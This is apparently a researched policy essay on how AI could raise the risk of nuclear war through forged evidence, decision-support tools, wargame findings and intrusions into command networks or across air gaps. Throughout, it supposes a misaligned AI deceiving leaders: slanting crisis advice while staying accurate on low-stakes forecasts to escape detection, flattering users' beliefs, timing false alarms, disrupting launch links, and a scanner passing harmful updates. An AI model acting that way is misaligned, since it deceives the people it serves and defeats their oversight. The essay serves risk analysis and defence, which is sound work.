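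Bayes's rule shows roughly how much that could matter, again with invented numbers. Suppose the prior probability of an attack is 1 in 1,000, and a sensor that gives a false signal 1% of the time reports one. The probability that the attack is real is then about 9%. If officials have also seen a video of an enemy leader declaring war, and think such a video is ten times as likely to appear before a real attack as otherwise, the probability rises to about 50%. If they know that forgeries are common and think the video is only twice as likely, it rises to about 17%. If a second sensor that misses just 5% of attacks then detects nothing, even the 50% estimate falls to about 5%.

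A deepfake alone is unlikely to cause a retaliatory launch, but one that coincided with a false alarm could make the alarm much more convincing. A misaligned AI that could also corrupt warning data could time the false alarm to coincide with the deepfake, whereas human forgers would have to rely on luck.

The sensors offer less protection against a first strike, because a president can order one without any sign of incoming missiles. Forged evidence that an enemy was about to attack might be enough to make leaders discuss a first strike. But they would usually have more time to check that evidence than a warning of incoming missiles, and three kinds of check could help.

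Authentication can establish who sent a message, but the sender may still be lying. Governments can agree in advance how to confirm each other's calls. Intelligence agencies can record where an image came from and whether software altered it, though a genuine image may still have a false caption. According to Dumbacher, the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already labels reports with machine-generated content.

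A hotline lets a leader ask the supposed attacker directly. Dumbacher wrote in December 2025 that Washington had one with Moscow but not with Beijing. A denial is weak evidence by itself, because a government planning a surprise attack would deny it too. A denial is more useful when the other side can check it. In 2008, India's foreign secretary told the American ambassador that "no one is mobilising", which outsiders could check against Indian troop movements.

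Intelligence staffs are also used to deception, and most would not accept an anonymous video as proof of an attack, but this protects a leader only if the leader listens to them. Trump asked his generals about the burning carrier, but Dumbacher warns that policymakers may trust what they see on their own devices over an intelligence assessment. The false report about the Chinese ship shows that staff can also miss an error when it is formatted like their own work.

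Dumbacher is probably too pessimistic about what a deepfake could do by itself, but her proposals don't depend on her being right about that. She suggests that the law might require presidents to consult congressional leaders before a first strike, or to give intelligence professionals time to validate the information behind it. Either rule would give someone the chance to make the kind of verification call that Zardari's staff skipped.

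## AI tools that advise leaders and their staffs in a crisis

The staff who protect a leader from deception use decision-support tools in their own work, so these tools don't have to get past them. An intelligence officer who would never accept an anonymous video as proof of an attack may accept a summary from the office's own software. In 2021, a US government commission predicted that AI would automate "some of the intermediate stages of the decision process" in nuclear and conventional operations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. Even if a person makes the final choice, as several governments have promised, they might be choosing from options the software prepared.

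### How a tool shapes a choice it does not make

A president in a crisis cannot read thousands of intelligence reports, so a person or an AI tool has to choose a few and summarize them. The choice of reports can mislead the president even if every sentence in the summary is true.

Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance of an enemy attack, and four reports arrive. Missile launchers have left their bases, and the enemy has cancelled its officers' leave. Each is twice as likely if an attack is coming. But the enemy's diplomats are still negotiating, and its leaders' families are still in the capital. Each is twice as likely if no attack is coming. If the four reports are independent, they cancel out, and the probability stays at 10%. If an AI tool's summary left out the two reassuring reports, officials relying on it would raise their estimate to about 31%. The numbers are hypothetical,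 but the example shows how much a tool could change a leader's view of a crisis without stating anything false.

The tool may also turn the evidence into a single probability. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an essay that imagines this happening on 1 May 2011, when President Barack Obama's advisers were judging whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Abbottabad. They disagreed about what largely the same information meant, and an AI system might have combined their views into a 63.7% probability that bin Laden was there. Obama would have had a more precise number, but he would not have known who disagreed or why.

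The essay also warns that the CIA, the State Department and the armed forces may all come to use the same few AI models. If the agencies then gave the president similar estimates, several groups of analysts would seem to have reached the same conclusion independently. This is a common-cause failure like those that can affect missile warning, but it would be harder to see because each agency would put its own name on its estimate.

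Finally, if the tool lists options, it could leave out one such as waiting, or describe a strike in detail and give waiting one line at the bottom. The order of the options matters most when leaders have little time. AI Frontiers notes that leaders tend to "lock in" on the first ideas they hear, and that American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options early in the Cuban missile crisis but had time to reject them.

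The predicted consequences of each option matter as well. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, in which people who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the projected number of American troop deaths rose. Survey answers are a poor guide to what a president would do, but these suggest that a tool could make a nuclear strike more acceptable without recommending one, by raising its estimate of how many soldiers would die in a conventional war.

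### Honest errors and a consistent slant

An ordinary tool exaggerates one threat and misses another, and the people who use it gradually learn where it is weak. A misaligned tool could make all its errors in the same direction. Each error could be small enough to pass as a reasonable judgement, and the tool could be accurate whenever the stakes were low.

The false report about the Chinese ship seems to have been accidental. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the analyst worked at Special Operations Command, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* adds that different parts of the government use different AI systems, with no single standard for checking their output. Officials still found the mistake because the chatbot had made a specific claim about the cargo.

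An estimated 30% chance of war is much harder to check. Suppose that a tool gives this figure in every serious crisis, when the real chance is 10%, and three crises pass without war. Three peaceful outcomes in a row would happen about 34% of the time if the tool were right (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and about 73% of the time if the real chance were 10%. They are only about twice as likely if the tool is slanted as if it is accurate. An officer who began with a 1 in 100 suspicion that it was slanted should raise this to about 2 in 100, which would hardly justify switching it off.

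The same tool might also make 200 routine forecasts, such as whether a particular warship will leave port this week. If it again gave a 30% chance when the true chance was 10%, about 20 ships would leave instead of the expected 60, and anyone who kept count would notice. But a tool that was slanted only in crises would pass this check, and its excellent record would give officers more reason to trust it in the next crisis.

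Even three crises may be too generous, because the response to an exaggerated warning can hide the error. If leaders put their forces on alert and no attack follows, they may conclude that the alert deterred the enemy and that the tool was right.

Testing can't easily make up for the lack of real cases. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) lists the difference between peacetime and crisis data among the main obstacles to making AI safe for nuclear decisions. Even an honest tool that did well in simulations could behave differently in a real crisis because it had never encountered one.

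A tool could also slant its advice towards what its user already believes. Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?* that AI may return leaders' own assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis". This could easily happen if developers had trained the system to earn high ratings. The slant would be particularly hard to detect, because the tool might exaggerate threats for a leader who expected war and play them down for one who didn't. These errors could cancel out when an engineer averaged them across all users, and the leaders would have little reason to complain.

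### What AI models did in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have studied AI models in wargames, but the models usually play the leaders rather than advise them. Two early studies from 2024 tested models that are now several generations old. Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to a later study's summary of their results, the models were much more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the scenario.

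In that later study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources, the fear of a first strike and a threat to a government's survival. Twelve games had an explicit deadline, and the other nine had none but ended after 40 turns at most.

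In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored each option to measure escalation, but the models saw only the descriptions. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each of four thresholds.

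| Threshold | What counted | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | Alerts, posturing or demonstrations, with no weapon used | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical use | Actual use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat | A threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic war | A full strategic nuclear exchange | 0% | 7% | 14% |

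In Payne's account of escalation, both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, and a signal could be as mild as an alert. Coverage of the study can make this sound like the rate of nuclear use. AI Frontiers, for example, reports that models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". Nuclear use was still very common, with a tactical nuclear strike in at least 16 of the 21 games. Each model made 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself, and the percentages for tactical use add up to 32 of the 42 appearances. Each game accounts for at most two of those 32.

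All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game about the fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. The actions GPT-5.2 had chosen, a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, were already extreme.

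*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises this rule because accidents could only make a crisis worse, and could happen only after a game had reached the level of nuclear signalling. This is a serious criticism, since Payne reports accidents in 86% of the games and the table counts the resulting actions, so accidents may also have raised the figures for tactical use. But accidents can't explain why the models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly they were losing. The mildest action they took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices.

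The models also responded aggressively to each other's threats. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. If a tool based on one of these models listed options in a real crisis, it might leave out concessions or rate them too low. Payne did not test this, because his models played leaders and had no human to persuade or obey.

The design of the games may also have encouraged escalation. The games had winners and losers, nobody could die, and the instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable. Gemini may have behaved erratically partly because it was playing that role well. For these reasons, and because the models in the study are no longer the newest, the percentages are not reliable estimates of what an AI would do in a real war.

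Payne's results on deadlines may be more useful than his totals. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios might have caused part of the increase. Still, an evaluator who tested the model only without deadlines would have greatly underestimated how often it used these weapons under a deadline.

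Claude's actions at the low end of the scale matched its public signals 84% of the time. In the middle of the scale, where nuclear use began, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. A slanted adviser that followed a similar pattern would be hard to catch. Bluffing an opponent is normal in a wargame, so these results don't show that Claude would mislead the people it worked for, but they do show that a model's reliability in minor matters may be poor evidence of its reliability when the stakes are high.

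### How readily people accept a machine's advice

A slanted tool can influence decisions only if people rely on it. They might do so because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured this bias in a 2024 experiment with members of the public in several countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft, received advice that supposedly came from a person or an AI, and could then change their answers.

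People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust its advice. Those with a little knowledge were more likely to rely on it too much, and this automation bias levelled off among those who knew the most. This is worrying for armed forces that have quickly given AI tools to large numbers of staff, many of whom probably now have a little knowledge. But the participants were identifying aircraft in an online experiment, which is much simpler than assessing an enemy's intentions, and they were not professional analysts with colleagues to consult.

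People may be less cautious about AI when they are busy than when they answer surveys. AI Frontiers cites a survey in which only 3% of Americans said people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". The officials who prepared to board the Chinese ship might well have given the same cautious answer, but they didn't know at first that AI had helped to write the report.

Pressure to act quickly could add to the problem. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper on nuclear decision-making, argues that decision-support tools may push leaders towards aggression by speeding up decisions to use force. According to Hindustan Times, one of the sources in the ship case said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster."

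### Whether leaders would listen

Nuclear specialists quoted in Al-Sibai's *Experts Concerned AI Is Going to Start a Nuclear War* fear a "slippery slope" in which leaders come to rely on AI so heavily that they launch when it tells them to. Peter Singer, an expert on military technology, rejects this idea in his essay for AI Frontiers. He thinks no leader would let an AI make the most important decision of their life, or even consult one about it. He expects authoritarian leaders to be even less willing because they dislike sharing authority.

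Singer also thinks armed forces have little need for AI in this role. AI helps them find and attack thousands of moving targets in a conventional war, but nuclear plans mostly concern large targets that planners have chosen in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved using AI in nuclear decisions.

He is probably right that leaders won't delegate a launch to an AI, but his claim that they wouldn't even ask one for advice looks weaker. Hohmann's *Trump and AI* quotes an AFP article describing reports that President Donald Trump spent hours using the chatbot Grok at a December 2025 meeting with Elon Musk, whose company makes it. Trump reportedly asked how Venezuelans might react if American forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok answered that many would welcome his downfall. American forces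 seized Maduro weeks later. There is no evidence that the chatbot's answer influenced the decision, and a raid on Caracas is a much smaller matter than a nuclear strike. But a leader who has asked a chatbot about one military operation seems unlikely to refuse on principle to ask about another.

South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, is another such leader. Before taking office, he said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for research and data analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions*. He later caused an outcry by citing Google's Gemini to answer his critics. The outcry supports Singer's point that voters would punish a leader who openly trusted AI with serious decisions. It might also make leaders keep quiet about using AI.

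Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House arms control official, doubts the danger for a different reason. He says that presidents do not trust such predictions. That distrust may protect a president from a prediction that everyone knows came from software. It protects a president much less in the case that worries Shanahan, where the president's advisers never learn that AI contributed to an assessment. Distrust could also do harm if a president ignored a tool that had correctly concluded that a warning was false.

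Singer accepts that AI indirectly makes nuclear war more likely, including by causing leaders to misjudge their enemies. He points out that errors are especially likely in war, because no two wars are alike and there are no data on fighting a nuclear one. He thinks this is a reason governments will not trust AI with nuclear decisions. The same problem would also make it hard for them to discover that a tool they already used for intelligence was slanted.

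Singer doubts that leaders would defer to AI, but Slovic and Lin (2026) worry about how AI affects leaders who still decide for themselves. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* argues that current systems could trigger a nuclear war by amplifying people's mental blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information. One such blind spot is psychic numbing, in which people feel less about each death as the number of deaths grows. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* found that psychic numbing increased support for nuclear strikes.

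This is a more convincing account of how AI could affect a confident president, who might ignore a machine's recommendation but would still have to interpret the information it produced. The experiments support the claim that people judge nuclear use badly. They provide much less evidence about how much AI worsens those judgements. Measuring that effect would require comparing similar groups with and without the tools. A well-designed tool might even improve judgement, for instance by reminding a leader of the deaths a strike would cause.

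Slovic and Lin's argument does not depend on misalignment, and remedies for information overload would not necessarily protect against a misaligned tool. The obvious remedy is to have software write a shorter summary. A misaligned tool would then have more influence, because the president and the staff would see fewer of the reports it left out. Governments could reduce this danger by having a second team of analysts read the original reports without the tool and write its own list of options to compare with the tool's. This would help only if the team worked independently, and it would take time that a president planning to launch on warning might not have.

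## What an intruder in nuclear command networks could and could not do

A misaligned AI that governments have not installed in their leaders' decision-support tools might instead break into the networks that carry warnings and orders. Launching missiles is the hardest thing an intruder could attempt, and several easier actions could still make nuclear war more likely.

In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) are sceptical of most warnings about cyberwar but make an exception for attacks on nuclear command. They think an intruder might blind sensors, insert false commands, suppress real ones or interfere with missile guidance. The ratings below are rough judgements, because governments keep their nuclear networks and hacking tools secret.

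| Effect | Main obstacles | Difficulty | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing a launch order that crews carry out | Codes, locks on the weapons, the two-person rule | Extremely high | Nuclear use that no leader ordered |
| Blocking launch orders | Many separate routes, airborne backups | Very high for all forces, lower for a few of them | Leaders fear they will soon be unable to retaliate |
| Blinding sensors | Several kinds of sensor, crews who report faults | High for the whole system, lower for one part | Leaders think an attack is starting |
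| Inserting false messages | Authentication, calls back to the sender | Depends on the message | Officers act on a false picture |
| Being discovered inside | None, since a failed intrusion is enough | Lowest | Leaders suspect that a rival is preparing to strike |

### Barriers to an unauthorised launch

Each safeguard on a launch protects against a different kind of failure. Authentication codes protect against forged orders, because crews would reject any order from an intruder who controlled a transmitter but lacked the codes. Electronic locks protect against someone who has a weapon but no permission to use it. The two-person rule protects against a single officer who is a traitor or whom an AI has deceived or blackmailed. The crew also has to launch the weapon by hand, for example by turning keys.

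Congress has tried to keep AI from weakening these safeguards. Its policy statement in the defence act for 2025, quoted by Hays, says that AI should not compromise the validation of orders or "the principle requiring positive human actions" in carrying them out.

The last barrier is weaker for missiles in silos than for submarines and bombers, which have crews on board. Minuteman silos are unmanned, and officers in an underground control centre some distance away send the launch command by cable, so only machinery connects the last human action to the missile. In an article published in Asharq Al-Awsat as *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked*, the nuclear command expert Bruce Blair warned that the missiles were designed to fire as soon as they received a short stream of code. An intruder would still have to produce the right code, and nothing in the public record shows that anyone outside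 the system has come close.

Blair also described a weakness that the Pentagon found in the mid-1990s. According to the extract in Hot Air's *Why our nuclear weapons can be hacked* (2017), outsiders could have gained control of a naval transmitter in Maine that sends launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy responded by radically changing its procedures for accepting such orders. Blair's account is hard to check because it rests on interviews with military officials, and an intruder who controlled the transmitter would still have needed a valid order. But if Blair was right, one of the barriers was much weaker than its designers believed, and the Navy learned this only because someone looked for weaknesses.

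Lindsay (2019) says that the difficulty of gaining covert control over nuclear command from a distance "cannot be overstated". This seems right for an American launch order, but it is less certain for countries with newer arsenals, whose safeguards outsiders know little about. Gartzke and Lindsay suspect that a country such as North Korea would be easier to penetrate.

### Blocking orders, blinding sensors and sending false messages

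The safeguards against false orders do not help deliver real ones. For that, the United States relies on having many nuclear command systems. The Air Force alone owns more than 100, according to Shanahan.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed these defences in an interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours. They were asking whether AI could help one state disarm another, not what a misaligned AI might do. Winter-Levy noted that the systems use different frequencies and software, and that some may not be digital. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. He thinks a cyberattack might delay a country's response but would be unlikely to prevent it.

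Even a complete break in communications might not prevent retaliation. Lalwani described the British "letter of last resort", a sealed instruction from the prime minister that each missile submarine carries. A commander who concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country opens the letter, which may contain an order to retaliate. Blocking communications could therefore raise the risk of a mistaken launch, which an intruder might not intend. A long silence should not be enough to convince a commander that Britain has been destroyed, but it would remove much of the evidence against that conclusion.

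Blinding all of a country's sensors would be about as hard as blocking all its orders, for similar reasons, but a partial failure might be enough to frighten its leaders. Gartzke and Lindsay cite the political scientist Stephen Cimbala, who fears that a government might strike first if gaps suddenly appeared in its warning system. Gartzke and Lindsay are less sure, because a government that discovers its own weakness might compromise.

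False messages are the hardest effect to rate, because they range from a forged launch order to a routine report that a radar is working. Some evidence suggests that governments have considered using them. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents that supposedly described CANOPY WING, a secret American programme of the Cold War. According to Gartzke and Lindsay, its proposals included computer-simulated voices that would give false commands to Soviet aircraft and submarines. The details are sketchy, and nobody has shown that the programme would have worked. Gartzke and Lindsay believe that the United States would have used it only together with a strike on Soviet nuclear forces, because its effects would eventually have worn off and the Soviet Union would then have expected an attack.

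That reasoning applies to a government that wants to win a war, but an AI that wanted two governments to distrust each other might be satisfied if the government it targeted recovered and expected an attack.

### The loss of contact with 50 missiles in 2010

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles for nearly 45 minutes. *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reports the Air Force's explanation that the base's control centres communicate with the missiles in set time slots, and that one centre "didn't wait to take its turn". Its signals arrived in the wrong slot, and the crews received information they could not verify.

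Investigators suspected a faulty circuit board, according to *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* (Pessin, 2010). The same type of part had failed at two other missile control centres in the late 1990s. Early press reports blamed a power failure, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010), but the Air Force said there had been no outage.

The crews saw error messages and warnings that the launch facilities were down. The missiles made up one of the base's three squadrons and a ninth of all American land-based missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010). The other two squadrons were unaffected. Officials found no sign of hacking and said the missiles could not have launched by accident, but they considered the problem serious enough to inform President Obama.

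Accounts differ on how much control the United States had lost. The Air Force said it had never lost the ability to launch the missiles (Associated Press, 2010), while Blair wrote that the crews could neither have fired them nor known whether an enemy was trying to. Both can be true, because officers in an airborne launch control centre could have taken over from the underground crews. In an April 2017 test of this kind of backup, a control system on an E-6 Mercury launched an unarmed Minuteman (photograph in Blair, 2018). Nobody activated the backups during the outage because the country was not on high alert.

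John Noonan, who had served in a missile squadron at the same base, called the incident "a big deal, no matter what the Administration says". He told a panel that he had seen crews lose contact with a single missile perhaps three or four times in 300 day-long shifts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. His complaint was about reliability, which matters here because if faults are common, a sudden silence caused by an intruder looks like another fault rather than something unusual.

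The incident shows that a single component can cut crews off from dozens of missiles without bringing any of them closer to launch. Security forces with television cameras had to check all 50 silos, which took several hours. That delay was manageable on a quiet Saturday, but in a crisis an incoming missile could have landed long before they finished. The president might have had to decide what to do without knowing whether someone had tampered with a ninth of the land-based force.

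### Why discovery can be dangerous

Governments have good reasons to spy on each other's nuclear networks in peacetime, but a government that finds an intruder cannot easily tell whether the intruder is only gathering information or preparing an attack. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that both involve many of the same methods. In a crisis, the government might fear that its weapons would soon stop responding and decide to use them while it could.

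Many specialists take this "use it or lose it" danger seriously. Ashton Carter, later the US defense secretary, warned in 1987 that the superpowers might become so worried about the vulnerability of their command systems that they would consider striking first. Herbert Lin's 2021 book *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* covers the weaknesses that could cause such fears, and Lalwani recommends it to governments that want to find their own. In *Cyber Warfare and Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) argues that cyberwarfare makes a conventional war more likely to turn nuclear by accident.

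Gartzke and Lindsay think that an intrusion nobody discovers is even more dangerous. Nuclear deterrence works best when each side knows what the other can do, while a cyberattack works only if it stays secret. They set out what might happen in a nuclear crisis between two states:

| What the target detects | If its network is intact | If its network is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely |
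| An intrusion it cannot fix | The rival can bluff, or the target strikes early | The rival can coerce it, or the target strikes early |
| An intrusion it believes it has fixed | Hostility grows | Hostility grows |

War becomes more likely in the top right-hand case because neither side sees a reason to back down. The attacker knows it has disabled the target's weapons, but the target still believes they work. The attacker cannot reveal its advantage, because the target would then repair the network.

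This argument depends on the attacking government knowing about the intrusion. If a misaligned AI secretly entered the network on its own, neither government would know, so neither would become bolder. The intrusion would change their behaviour only if the AI used it or told a human partner about it. The cases in which the target detects something apply much more directly to an AI. They do not require a successful intrusion, because Gartzke and Lindsay include false alarms and deliberate deceptions that make an intact network look compromised.

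### What players did when their networks were vulnerable

The best test of the "use it or lose it" argument gives it little support. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams of four to six. Each team played the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state in two crises with an equally strong rival. In the milder crisis, the rival seized a disputed region. In the more severe one, it invaded and was considering a nuclear strike.

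Schneider and colleagues randomly gave some teams a way to cut off the rival's ability to launch nuclear weapons. They told others that the rival had the same access to their network. The remaining teams were given both conditions or neither.

| What the team was told | Put nuclear forces on alert in the milder crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side has access | 28% | 0% |
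| Only the rival has access | 28% | 0% |
| Both sides have access | 38% | 11% |
| Only the team has access | 41% | 21% |

The teams in the second row had the most reason to fear losing their weapons, but many of their players said that the vulnerability made them more cautious, partly because they doubted that their weapons would work. Only teams that could attack the rival's network used nuclear weapons, which Schneider and colleagues attribute to overconfidence. They had described each side's access to the other's network in nearly identical, uncertain terms, but players tended to trust their own access and play down the rival's. In the severe crisis, over 30% of the teams without access included an attack on the rival's network in their plans anyway.

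Only about ten teams used nuclear weapons, so the difference between 11% and 21% may be chance. The difference between teams with access and teams without is less likely to be. The players also faced no live opponent, and a written notice that a rival could disable their weapons is much less frightening than watching 50 missiles vanish from the screen. The wargame therefore weakens the claim that vulnerable states will rush to strike, but a government whose network is visibly failing might still do so.

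It also showed a slower danger in how teams protected themselves. Some vulnerable teams gave launch authority to lower-ranking commanders or planned to automate retaliation. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons against a successful attack on the command network, even if there had been no nuclear attack. Under that rule, an AI could cause a nuclear launch just by disrupting the network. Winter-Levy likewise warns that states that fear interference with their command systems may delegate launch authority, which would raise the risk of accidents.

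### Whether the lack of a rehearsal would restrain an AI

Winter-Levy thinks disabling a rival's nuclear command is difficult mainly because the attacker has to knock out as much of it as possible at once, with as little warning as possible. A cyberattacker would also have to break into networks that are probably among the best protected a country has, and would probably need to stay inside them for a long time, which gives the defenders more chances to find it. The attacker also can't rehearse on the real network, because the target might mistake a test for the start of a first strike. It has to practise on a model instead, and the model's accuracy is limited by what the attacker knows about a highly secret system. A government that gets any of this wrong could lose its cities, so it needs to be almost certain the attack will work before it acts.

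These are strong reasons for a government not to try to disarm a rival this way, but they are much weaker for an AI that only needs to cause confusion. Suppose, for illustration, that ten independent links carry launch orders. A government with a 90% chance of disabling each link would disable all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9^10), which is far too low for a first strike. An AI with just a 10% chance of disrupting each link would disrupt at least one about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). Extra links make it much harder to cut off all launch orders, but they also give an intruder more places to cause a visible fault.

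One visible fault may achieve nothing. In 2010 the crews isolated the problem and restored contact, and the armed forces did not go on alert. An AI that wanted a stronger reaction would have to predict how officials would behave when frightened, and it could not rehearse that either. The wargame suggests that officials might become more cautious. The AI would also risk exposing itself, so a patient AI with a lot to lose would have good reason to leave the network alone. An AI that expected to be shut down soon, or that did not look far ahead, would have less reason to do so.

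The restraint is even weaker for an AI that a government has installed to defend its own network. It would work with the real system every day and see how staff respond to ordinary faults, so it would not need to practise on a model.

A lack of testing could even help a misaligned AI that works for the attacker. If a government asked its AI whether it could shut down a rival's nuclear command, and the AI exaggerated the chances, the government could not check the answer without risking a war. Lalwani doubts that a president would believe an AI that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were, and a careful president would not. But the players in the wargame were very confident in access they had never tested, and some planned to use it to open the way for air strikes on the rival's nuclear forces.

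## How far air gaps protect nuclear systems

An air gap, the physical separation of a computer system from outside networks, should stop most intruders. A hacker in another country, or an AI running in a distant data centre, cannot send anything directly to an isolated computer. People have to carry new data or software in by hand.

Some systems described as air-gapped are only partly isolated. A missile warning centre needs satellite and radar data within seconds, so it cannot be cut off completely. Its network can stay separate from the public internet and receive data over dedicated lines, which engineers can build to carry data in only one direction. An incoming one-way line prevents an intruder from stealing secrets through it, but it can still carry false data.

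Isolation also deprives an intruder of feedback. Hackers rely heavily on trying something, seeing how the system responds and adjusting. A malicious program on an isolated computer has to work without further help, and whoever made it may never learn whether it worked.

### The case for isolation

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, doubt that advanced AI would make it easy for one country to disable another's nuclear arsenal. They write that American nuclear weapons "are not networked" and "cannot be directly hacked".

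Goldstein and Salib also point out that the weapons are simple by today's standards. The first nuclear bombs contained no computers. Missiles use microprocessors for guidance but can run on technology that engineers of the 1950s would have recognised. The arsenal is spread across silos, bombers and submarines, so an AI that broke into one of these systems would not automatically gain access to the other two. They warn against imagining an AI so powerful that no obstacle could stop it, and they expect governments to strengthen their defences if the danger grew.

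Simple equipment offers real protection. Errors are easier to find in a small program because an engineer can read all of it, and a mechanical switch has no software to corrupt. Much of the documentation for nuclear equipment is also secret, so an AI would probably have learned little about the equipment in training.

But the description "not networked" is true of warheads but not of Minuteman missiles, whose silos are connected by cable to their control centres. In 2010, a fault at one centre cut crews off from 50 missiles. The network is closed to outsiders, which is a good defence. Goldstein and Salib themselves accept that an advanced AI might attack the systems that transmit launch orders. They are also asking whether an AI could disarm a country, which is much harder than frightening its government into a mistake.

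Some of the defences they foresee would be dangerous too, such as a system that launches automatically unless someone sends a cancelling signal at regular intervals. Isolating such a system better would not help if it made the signal less reliable.

### What still has to cross the gap

A nuclear force completely cut off from the outside would be useless, because it could not receive warnings or orders. Without repairs, it would also stop working within a few years.

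| What crosses | Why it has to | What could go wrong | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Commanders need warnings within minutes | False or missing detections | A different kind of sensor with its own line and computers |
| Software updates | Programmers correct errors and adapt to new missiles | A harmful change inside a genuine update | Independent review before installation |
| Spare parts | Equipment wears out | A counterfeit or altered part | Trusted suppliers and inspection |
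| Maintenance staff | Someone has to install the updates and parts | A mistake, or a technician whom someone has deceived or blackmailed | Two people on every job |
| Orders | Crews must be able to hear the president | A forged or blocked order | Codes and several separate routes |

Spies can compromise equipment that isn't connected to a network. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defense secretary, describes one case in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013). From the late 1970s, Soviet intelligence received every keystroke from 16 IBM typewriters in the American embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad. The United States found out only because a friendly intelligence service told it. Electric typewriters are among the simplest and most isolated office equipment, so the case weakens the argument that old technology is safe. However, the typewriters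 only leaked information, and secretly altering a missile so that it malfunctions on command would be much harder.

The board also found that counterfeit parts had entered American military systems on a wide scale through commercial suppliers. Many of those systems use the same processors, often from foreign factories that the Pentagon cannot supervise, so one altered design could affect several systems that planners thought were independent.

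An AI would need a person or a company to carry something across an air gap for it. The chance of success depends on the number of deliveries and on how well people inspect them. For example, suppose an isolated system receives 500 deliveries of data, software and parts a year, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing something harmful. Without inspection, the chance that at least one harmful delivery gets in during the year is about 39% (1 − 0.999^500). An inspection that catches 90% of harmful deliveries reduces this to about 5%, and a second, independent inspection that is equally effective reduces it to about 0.5%.

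If both inspections use the same scanning software and miss the same things, the second adds nothing and the chance stays at 5%. This is one reason to be careful about using AI to check updates for isolated networks. AI may be very good at finding errors, but a misaligned scanner could choose what to let through.

### Isolated systems that intruders have reached

In 2008, malicious software got into the US military's classified networks, even though they are separate from the public internet, because an ordinary user plugged in an infected flash drive. William Lynn, then the deputy defense secretary, described the episode in a 2010 article in Foreign Affairs, and the Defense Science Board calls it a "significant compromise". Neither public account suggests that it affected nuclear command.

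The most famous breach of an air gap is Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 after it had damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially confirmed this. The plant's control computers had no direct connection to the internet. Stuxnet made the operators' screens show normal readings while the centrifuges were failing. Similar deception in a warning centre would hide a real attack, or a sensor fault, from the officers on duty.

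Neither case suggests that crossing an air gap is easy. Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of one particular plant, and probably years of preparation. The Defense Science Board ranks attackers in six tiers. The bottom tiers use publicly known weaknesses, and the top two can spend billions of dollars and several years creating new ones in well-protected systems. In 2013 the board thought that only a few countries, such as the United States, China and Russia, had reached that level. An AI might supply much of the expertise cheaply, but it would still need access to the supply chain or to insiders.

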